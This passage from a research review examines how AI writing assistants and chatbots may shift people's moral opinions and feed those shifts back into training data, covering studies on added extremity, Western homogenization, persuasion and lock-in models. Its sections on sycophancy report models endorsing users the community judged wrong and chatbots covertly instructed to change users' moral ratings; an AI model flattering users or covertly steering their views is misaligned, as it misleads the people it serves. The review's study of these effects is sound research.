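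A method called reranking worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted, from a writer's bullet points, what stance readers would see in a paragraph the writer wrote alone. The other predicted what stance they would see in a given AI paragraph. The chatbot wrote several candidates, and the software chose the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own, penalizing candidates that were too extreme more heavily than those that were too moderate. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4.

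But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version to their own in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. Writers had welcomed the gains in confidence and clarity, and reranking removed about a quarter of those gains. Readers who found a paragraph extreme also tended to find it confident and clear, so it was hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

This gives developers a reason to leave the extremity in. The extremity could also get back into training through ratings. If a company treated writers' choices between drafts as evidence of what people want, it would reward the added extremity along with the added clarity. Röttger and colleagues think the distortions probably arose in a similar way, because raters favoured answers that sounded confident and well informed.

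The same qualities may make the text more persuasive. In another experiment, nearly 8,000 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, and unclear where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself makes the text persuasive. But AI assistance changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones, so the human paragraphs in the high-distortion group were probably less persuasive to begin with, which could account for part of the difference.

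The writers were all paid volunteers with little at stake. Someone writing to a newspaper about assisted dying under her own name might edit more carefully. Because the writers supplied their own positions, the study mainly shows how AI changes the force of an opinion, and is weaker evidence of whether AI changes which side people take.

### Suggestions that pull towards one culture

An assistant can also favour the habits of one group of writers without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half received short suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not ask for Western suggestions, but the model's first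 suggestion was always Christmas for the festival and pizza or sushi for the food.

The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Indians who used the assistant moved closer to the way Americans wrote unaided, and Americans who used it moved about half as far toward unaided Indian writing. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 91 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 84 percent when they wrote with it. For the emails, which hardly mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

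The change is probably real, since several different tests found it, but the significance levels for similarity look overstated because Agarwal and colleagues treated thousands of essay pairs as independent, although each person's essays appear in many pairs. The evidence that people changed their choices is weak. Three essays that Indians wrote with AI named sushi as a favourite food and none written without AI did, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas was almost the same in both groups.

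None of the tasks asked for a moral opinion, but the examples suggest how writing could lose moral content. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An essay written with AI focused on lights, sweets, new clothes and gifts. Both writers liked the festival, but a model trained on the second essay would learn little about why it is sacred. Moral reasons that depend on a religious tradition could similarly disappear from assisted writing, even if people still reached the same verdicts.

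How similar people's essays become seems to depend on which model they write with. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with different models, and the essays were more alike when the model's suggestions were less varied. If post-training reduces the variety of a model's answers, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, people who write with the post-trained model will probably write more similar essays.

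### What has happened to published writing

Laboratory tasks are short, and participants know they are being studied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. If chatbots had made this writing more uniform, its vocabulary should have narrowed once authors could use them.

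The papers' vocabulary became more varied. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a standard measure of how long a text runs before it starts repeating words rose by 19 percent. Sentence length varied as much as before. In samples of 25 papers from each year, the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent for a decade. It rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39 percent in 2026. Chatbots can't have started the rise, because it began three years before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT.

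Other field evidence points towards convergence. Kosch and colleagues cite Sourati and colleagues, who analysed 880,000 texts and found that using language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. Both results may be right, since one concerns research papers from a single field and the other covers many kinds of writing.

The CHI study is also a limited test of AI's influence. The conference grew quickly, its authors and topics changed, and in 2021 it replaced its page limit with a word limit. Many papers probably involved little or no AI, so an average over all papers would dilute any effect on the authors who used it. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22 percent of computer science papers showed signs of AI use in late 2024.

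Another result from Kosch and colleagues may bear on hardening. Words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" and "demonstrate", rose from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000 words between the two periods, the largest three-year increase in the conference's history. Words that soften a claim, such as "may" and "suggest", barely changed. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes writers sound more confident. But a word count can't show whether the claims became bolder, and Kosch and colleagues did not establish that AI caused the increase.

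### Style, topic and moral opinion

Writing can become narrower in content even as its vocabulary widens. Vocabulary measures capture the variety of words within each text, not how much texts differ from one another. For example, a hundred posts against the death penalty could all use richer language and all make the same argument about wrongful convictions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary with AI than without it, but their essays also became more similar to one another and to the Americans' essays.

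Authors can also correct a habit of style once they notice it. The word "delve" became about nine times more common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2024, as chatbots spread, but by 2026 it had returned to its old level. An earlier study cited by Kosch and colleagues found that several such words declined after people learned to associate them with AI. Writers have a much harder time noticing that a suggestion has replaced an argument they would otherwise have thought of, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the assistant's slant.

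Choice of topic probably falls in between. A research paper has to contribute something new, which limits how far its content can converge with other papers'. A blog post about eating meat doesn't have to be original, and its author may be happy to repeat a familiar argument that an assistant offers. Bhat and colleagues' results suggest that she often will.

Moral verdicts may be the hardest part of a piece for an assistant to change, because people usually have them before they start writing. The experiments with slanted assistants show that verdicts can change when a model argues consistently for one side. An ordinary chatbot that starts from the writer's own position seems more likely to change the tone and supporting reasons than the verdict. To test this, researchers would need to follow people who write publicly about moral questions, such as newspaper columnists or regular forum contributors,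 and compare each person's verdicts and arguments before and after they began using AI.

### Why filters miss this text

A developer who wants human moral views can try to remove model-written pages from a web crawl. These pages are hard to detect, and even a perfect detector would leave most of the influence described here in place. The woman who publishes a post about meat after using a chatbot has read it, approved it and put her name on it. If the model gave her only the idea, she may have written every word herself. If the developer asked whether the post expressed her own opinion, she would probably say yes. Röttger and colleagues' writers did much the same when they chose the model's paragraph because it reflected their view better.

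Discarding every post that a model has touched would remove the model's influence, but it would also remove the moral views of people who used AI only to correct their grammar. Those views are their own, and people who write in a second language may depend on AI more. Kosch and colleagues point out that detection software also tends to flag human text that departs from standard English. The filter could therefore narrow the range of views that remain.

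Writing with AI could affect the loop as much as unfiltered model output does. In the example used earlier, 40 percent of human text condemns eating meat, and each model condemns it 4 percentage points more often than its training text did. Suppose a filter removes everything that a model wrote alone. Suppose also that half of the remaining posts come from people who wrote with the latest model, and that the mix of views in those posts is halfway between the ordinary human mix and the model's. The condemning share of the training text then settles at about 41.3 percent, the same as when a quarter of the training set was pure model output. If all the writers used the model, it would settle at 44 percent. Nobody has measured outside the laboratory how far AI-influenced moral writing moves towards a model's views.

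## Does talking with AI change people's moral judgements?

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she wronged her sister, and months later writes about family loyalty without using AI. If the conversation changed her mind, her writing could still carry the model's leanings into training data.

Most experiments on such conversations, like those with slanted writing assistants, have used chatbots with instructions to push people in a particular direction.

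### Arguing from duty or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. They gave one the principles of deontology, which judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, and the other the principles of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, in two or three exchanges per dilemma. After each discussion, participants decided alone whether the harmful act in the dilemma was appropriate.

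The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate people's reasons for rejecting harm, which a simple count of rejections would not reveal. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm serves a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be justified, so it is wrong under both principles. In the standard calculation, the utilitarian score is the share of harms a person rejects in the second set minus the share they reject in the first. The deontological score is the share they reject in the first set, divided by 1 minus the utilitarian score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms in the second set and five of the ten in the first would score 0.4 for utilitarianism (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.83 for deontology (0.5/0.6).

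The larger experiment had 274 American participants, about a third of whom used no chatbot. The table gives average scores, rescaled so that zero is the average across all participants, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Deontological score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | −0.18 (0.81) | 0.01 (0.77) |
| Deontological chatbot | 0.45 (0.82) | −0.59 (0.82) |
| Utilitarian chatbot | −0.28 (1.20) | 0.62 (1.04) |

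Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Compared with using no chatbot, using the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by a d of 0.77 and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. Using the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and left deontological scores about the same.

Much of the effect lasted at least two weeks. In a separate experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, then with a chatbot a week later, and then alone again after another two weeks. About 72 percent of the deontological chatbot's effect and 81 percent of the utilitarian chatbot's remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may instead have remembered their earlier answers.

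Participants in the larger experiment afterwards rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, which was a better test of whether the change went deeper. By raising deontological scores, the deontological chatbot reduced people's stated likelihood of voting for each policy by an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies included free choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists, so this was not a shift to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people anxious to avoid wrongdoing prefer to leave existing policy alone.

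The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's consequences would be. These estimates also assume that the deontological scores caused the change in policy views. The experiment can't establish this because it randomly assigned the chatbots, not the scores.

### A chatbot that takes the other side

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that argued against their judgement. Its hidden instructions were to make the person more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. After rating each of the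 other four acts, participants chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 26 people with complete results in both directions, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for acts they had judged mildly and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for acts they had judged harshly. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0, while ratings of the acts they had not discussed stayed at about 5.4.

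Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.74 to 1.58 straight after the chats and 1.04 to more than 2 at the follow-up two weeks later, and they say the effect strengthened. This is doubtful, because the further change in the ratings could be due to chance. The effect sizes also look miscalculated. An effect of 1.58 among 26 people would have given a far more decisive significance test result than the paper reports. The published figures fit together much better if the reported effect sizes are really the standard deviations of people's changes. If so, dividing the average changes by these standard deviations gives initial effects of about 0.8 for stricter ratings and 0.5 for more lenient ones, and about 0.65 and 0.5 at the follow-up. These effects are still substantial, but they did not grow over the two weeks.

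Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same acts again, which is the direction in which this chatbot pushed. The researchers therefore checked high ratings of acts that participants had not discussed. These had not fallen after five minutes, so the immediate effect seems real. But they had fallen two weeks later, which makes it harder to attribute the lasting leniency to the chatbot.

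The chats had little effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. A small overall shift had disappeared by the follow-up, although people the chatbot had urged to be stricter wanted harsher punishment then than they had at the start. The instructions targeted only ratings of immorality, which may explain the weak effect on punishment.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. That inference is weak, because people can like a chatbot and still notice that it keeps arguing against their view.

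Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's mind, so their leanings, such as the leniency towards disloyalty that Kirgis found in many models, would probably influence each user less than these instructed chatbots did. But those leanings could reach many more people.

### How a model can enlarge a small bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers then labelled 65 percent of new sets "more sad".

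Another 50 people judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's, and could then change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the model's answer differed. More importantly, they learned the model's bias and applied it in their initial answers. These were "more sad" 50 percent of the time before they had seen any of the model's answers, and 61 percent of the time in the last of six blocks of trials.

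The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot trained one version on correct answers, with 3 percent switched to create a slight bias, and its bias was also 3 percent. They trained another on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it gave that answer every time. When the pictures don't help predict the answers, always answering "more sad" matches 53 percent of the training answers, while giving that answer at random 53 percent of the time matches only about 50 percent.

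This is pure sharpening. A model that had to give a single verdict on a disputed moral question could do the same, but a language model can vary its answers.

When people passed their answers to other people, the bias did not grow. Participants also changed their answers less often when they disagreed with another person, doing so about 11 percent of the time. Part of the difference was due to how the answers were labelled. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants still learned the bias, but less of it.

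Judging faces at a glance is a poor substitute for judging euthanasia, because few people have convictions about the average mood of 12 strangers and so they have little reason to resist influence. The task also has correct answers, which define what counts as a bias. In a similar task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, but moral questions have no answer key against which to measure such an improvement. The experiment shows that people can absorb a model's leanings through repeated exposure, without hearing any argument, but not that they would do so against a moral conviction. The researchers also did not train a new model on the altered answers.

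Another of their experiments tested something closer to a social judgement. People had to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, depicted financial managers as white men 85 percent of the time. After viewing these pictures, people chose the white man 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

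### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question.

Agreement of this kind can make people on both sides of a dispute more certain. Suppose two sisters quarrel and each is 60 percent sure that she was in the right. Each expects an impartial adviser to support her 80 percent of the time if she was right and 40 percent of the time if she was wrong. Support from such an adviser should make her 75 percent sure. But if a chatbot would have supported her either way, its support is not evidence that she was right, and she should stay at 60 percent. If both sisters mistake that chatbot for an impartial adviser,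 both will become more confident.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that participants often wrongly called agreeable models objective, fair or honest. The researchers also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of cases.

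In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who received disapproval, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, when participants wrote letters to the other person, 50 percent of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproval.

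The study had no group without AI and no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell whether endorsement hardened people's views or disapproval softened them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral condition would be difficult to design.

Research on political opinions also links agreement from AI to hardened views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The topics included abortion and gun control, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. But standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Models sometimes shifted attitudes, but only when explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

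Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, and their results challenge the idea that agreeable advice drives people apart. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including how much money to give someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks.

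This is probably because a one-sided reply can still contain considerations that are new to the user. Participants also became more accurate on tasks with correct answers. When the researchers made the chatbot much more agreeable, the convergence largely disappeared. Its agreement pushed people apart, but the information in its replies offset this, so they ended up no further apart than people who didn't use AI.

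Judging who was to blame for a quarrel differs from deciding how much to give someone, because the user has a self-image to defend and the chatbot has less information to offer when it hears only one side. A chatbot's agreement therefore seems most likely to harden moral opinion in personal conflicts.

The two studies' results also differ on whether people want agreement. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the endorsing model's replies higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again, so training on user ratings could encourage endorsement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-agreeable version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. People may prefer approval to criticism but dislike obvious flattery, in which case training on ratings would encourage agreement only up to a point.

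Training a model to argue better may not stop it from siding with whoever tells the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model for the quality of its moral arguments. The model sided with the narrator from both perspectives of the same conflict in 45 percent of cases before training and 44 percent after. Its share of indirect, hedged replies fell from 26 to 6 percent, so a model like this could support both sisters and sound surer about it.

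### Together or apart

Whether conversations with AI make people's moral judgements more alike depends on where each person starts and on how far and in which direction they move. In the invented example below, two people rate how wrong an act is, on a scale from 1 to 9, before and after they talk with different kinds of chatbot.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
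| Before | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Draws both a quarter of the way towards 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 4.5 |
| Moves both up by half a point | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Argues against each person's view | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agrees with each person's view | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 7 |

A chatbot with one fixed outlook narrows the range of opinion only if people far from that outlook move more than people close to it. This apparently did not happen in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where opinions shifted but did not become less varied. Deontological scores were as spread out among people who used the deontological chatbot as among people who used no chatbot. Utilitarian scores were more spread out among people who used the utilitarian chatbot, with a standard deviation of 1.04 instead of 0.77, perhaps because some people accepted its arguments and others resisted.

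People's moral judgements can diverge when they use chatbots with different outlooks. If half of a population used one of these two chatbots and half used the other, the standard deviation of the population's utilitarian scores would be about 1.1. Competition between developers could therefore preserve moral differences, provided that their models really differ.

People's moral judgements converge when a chatbot argues against each user, and they also seem to converge when it gives everyone the same information. They diverge when it agrees with each user, unless its replies also contain enough new information. A single chatbot can have both effects, for instance by making users more certain of opposing verdicts while making their reasons more alike. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. After such replies, two sisters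 who had quarrelled could each become surer that she was right and stop considering the other's point of view.

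## Has the whole loop been shown to operate?

No one seems to have followed moral opinions around the whole loop, from people to a model, back to people and into the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, comes closest. It combines a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity with the help of one AI adviser. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement with some random error. Each person then combines all their own measurements with the adviser's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The adviser combines everyone's latest estimates with measurements of its own.

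People in this model mistakenly treat the AI's view as independent evidence. A woman who tells a chatbot that eating meat is wrong may become more confident when a later version, trained on conversations like hers, agrees with her. If she then writes more confidently, the next version can learn that confidence too.

How far this goes depends on the weight the adviser gives each person's estimate, λ₁, and the weight each person gives the adviser's estimate, λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the stated precision in full, and 0.1 means dividing it by ten. Each time confidence passes from the people to the adviser and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of people plus one for the adviser.

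If this product is below 1, the borrowed confidence fades. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a little each round, so the group's estimate stops responding to them. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then settles on a wrong value. If the product is 1 or below, everyone eventually reaches the true value. The table applies their equations to 100 people and one adviser (N = 101).

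| Both weights | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | One person's confidence after 20 rounds | Where estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | As if from 27 measurements | The true value |
| 0.1 | 1 | As if from 120 measurements | The true value |
| 0.2 | 4 | As if from about a million measurements | A false value |

By round 20, each person has taken 20 measurements, and the whole group, including the adviser, has taken 2,020. In the last row, people are about 500 times more confident than all 2,020 measurements would justify.

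But a value counts as "false" here if it is off by any amount. By the same equations, the typical error of the final estimate in the last row is less than a tenth of that of a single measurement. Someone who ignored the adviser would need well over 100 rounds of measuring alone to do better. The more serious problem is that the group becomes too confident to correct the remaining error.

### Would the threshold apply to moral opinion?

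The basic theorem assumes that trust never changes. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in still occurs if trust varies between people and changes slowly, provided the combined product always stays above 1 by some margin. Trust could fall too low to meet this condition if people realised that a chatbot was repeating its users' opinions and discounted its answers.

If 100 million people used one adviser, weights just above 0.0001 would be enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to reduce their trust as groups grow. For example, a poll of 5 million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the adviser averaged its users, each of the N − 1 people would have a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. Nobody has measured either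 weight for a real chatbot.

Competition between advisers helps only if they learn from different people. If two advisers each served half of the 100 people in the table, the product at weights of 0.2 would fall from 4 to 2. Both groups would still lock in, but perhaps on different values. If both advisers learned from everyone and people divided their trust equally between them, the product would stay at 4.

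Letting people talk to one another wouldn't prevent lock-in either, because conversation can also lead them to count the same evidence twice. The general form of the theorem implies that 101 people who all talked to one another would lock in without any AI if they gave each other's opinions a weight of just over 0.01. If so, most close communities would have locked in long before chatbots existed. But people do sometimes change their minds when they see new evidence, so they probably discount repeated opinions better than the model assumes.

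The model's hardest assumption to transfer to ethics is that there is a true value to find. Two people may disagree about euthanasia because one cares more about autonomy, and neither has made a measurement error. The model cannot represent this difference, because in it everyone is estimating the same quantity. If a moral question has no true answer, it makes no sense to say that people will converge on a false one. The mechanism could still operate, because people can become surer of an opinion when they hear it repeated, even if the question has no true answer. The model therefore gives better reason to expect moral opinions to harden than to expect their range to narrow.

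It also shows why loss of diversity is a poor test for lock-in. Below the threshold, people's estimates converge too, because everyone learns the truth. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that loss of diversity is a weaker condition than lock-in, but they use it as their main sign of lock-in in the rest of their work.

### A simulated population

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The topics came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One was the claim that population decline is great for future young generations. Another was the claim that *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics. The others were the quality of public discourse since Donald Trump's election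 in 2016 and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority read a selection of the simulated people's beliefs and stated a view, and the simulated people then updated their own. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the population converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the population began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report convergence on extremes in eight runs, which included different starting distributions.

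The instructions may explain much of this. They required the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance", to avoid calling the issue complex, and to state their belief in fewer than ten words. They also described the authority as an expert and required it to choose its view from existing beliefs. Such rules are likely to eliminate moderate and qualified positions. In Kovač and colleagues' retraining chains on senators' tweets, which had no such rules, extreme positions became rarer.

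All 100 simulated people were also copies of one model, so they shared its leanings and readiness to defer. This alone could pull them towards the same view, by the logic of the convergence theorem for transmission chains. A comparison with an authority that never learned from the population would show how much of the convergence came from simple deference, but Qiu and colleagues do not seem to have run one. The authority learned only by reading beliefs in its prompt, so the simulation involved no retraining.

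### What people asked ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "pregnancy". They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad clusters nearer the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5 percent of concepts that a model rated as most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

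They measured variety with a score they call lineage diversity. For each pair of concepts from users' messages, they found the smallest branch of the tree that contains both, and divided the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch. They then averaged the results over all pairs. Lineage diversity is 1 − log(A)/log(N), where A is this average and N is the number of concepts in the whole tree.

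For example, in a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if every pair shares only the whole tree, 0.5 if the smallest branch each pair shares has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

This score is very sensitive to repetition. If one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and the rest are rare and unrelated, 1 percent of pairs are identical and the score drops to about 0.33. A single election or popular prompt could therefore lower it substantially, even if people's other questions stayed just as varied. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same text as many others, which should reduce this problem but wouldn't remove a fashionable topic.

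The lineage diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialised tasks from one model to the other, but they concede that this wouldn't explain the difference in value-laden concepts.

They also tested whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on what people ask change gradually, so a kink, or sudden change in the trend's slope, would suggest that the new version had caused it. The data covered three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The trend in value-laden lineage diversity bent downward at all three, but other measures gave weak or conflicting results for the last GPT-3.5 switch. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops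 in diversity", but a kink can occur without diversity dropping on the day of the switch.

A further analysis tracked the most active 1 percent of users to check whether the changes were due to different people using the site. After each update, these users' concepts became less varied on all six measures. Only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure, value-laden lineage diversity, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measures would be.

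Even a clear kink would establish only part of the loop. It could show that a new version changed what people typed, but not that earlier users' messages had made the version different. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had learned from newer human data. A new version may also differ in abilities or style, and either could change what people use it for.

The larger difficulty for moral opinion is that the analysis counts topics rather than opinions. If one user asks for arguments in favour of euthanasia and another for arguments against it, both have raised the same concept. During an abortion referendum, lineage diversity might fall sharply because so many people were asking about abortion, even as their opinions became more divided. Conversely, people could ask about a wide range of moral questions and all take the same view on each. Many messages don't express an opinion, since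 users also ask for help with essays, translations and fiction.

No independent replication or detailed critique of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* seems to have appeared. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity fell after updates.

### What other models of the loop predict

Economists and other researchers have modelled similar loops. Peterson coined the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the ideas in circulation. *Doom Researching* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the same loop, driven by models that mostly produce what is typical of their training text. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that chatbots are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers who all relied on Google's top results could narrow ideas in the same way, but that AI makes producing derivative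 articles much cheaper.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the same term differently. In its model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of what they learn becomes available to others. An AI that gives accurate personal advice gives people less reason to make that effort. Each person may decide better today, but the community's stock of general knowledge shrinks.

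The loop could weaken moral thought by reducing the supply of new human writing, even if chatbots gave excellent, unbiased advice. Someone who works out for herself whether she wronged her sister may talk it over with friends or write about it, and give other people a new way to think about loyalty. If a chatbot settles the question for her in five minutes, other people don't get to learn from her reasoning.

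Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that general knowledge can vanish if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their own effort in response. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back. They cite a study that found that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, or put the time they saved into harder problems. Evidence about moral effort is even scarcer. People also argue about ethics because they enjoy it or feel obliged to, so they may not stop just because an answer is available.

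*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the conversation between people that Qiu and colleagues left out of their human–AI model. Each person starts with one piece of information, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI also averages everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. The population always reaches a consensus, with or without the AI, so the question is how much each group influences that consensus.

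Suppose a majority group makes up two thirds of the population, and people are four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to someone outside it. Without AI, the majority has 75 percent of the influence on the consensus instead of 67 percent, because its members hear one another's views often. Now add an AI that gets a fifth of everyone's attention and draws half of each new answer from current beliefs. If its training data represents everyone equally, the majority's influence falls to 71 percent. If the majority gets 90 percent of the weight in the data, its influence rises to 81 percent.

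Feedback can thus strengthen or weaken a minority's voice, depending on who supplies the training data. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that when an AI updates too quickly, almost no choice of training weights makes beliefs more accurate across all the social networks and habits of use they consider. Slower updating makes such a choice possible. They also find that specialised local sources, each trained on the people who know a topic best, always improve accuracy compared with having none. Replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. These results, too, assume that there is a right answer.

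Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people working in pairs. Each person can do their share, leave it to AI or do nothing, and both partners split the benefit. The researchers assume that AI output gets worse as more people use it, so each user saves some effort but makes the AI worse for everyone else. They prove that if people would have done the work without AI, and the decline is steep enough that some still do it themselves, average welfare ends up lower than before AI existed. In their illustrative example, half the population uses AI and average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

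They place journalism and poetry in this category, and moral essays might belong there too. But the result depends on the assumption that quality declines, and AI-assisted moral writing could become more uniform while readers still liked it.

Other models predict good or bad outcomes depending on conditions. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), people decide how much to tell an AI about what they want, and each round's output sets the AI's statistical prior for the next. From the same starting point, diversity can recover or disappear depending on how the effort of using the AI changes over time. Simulations in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) show healthy growth when AI contributes a moderate share of new content and people also study for themselves, but collapse when AI dominates both content creation and learning.

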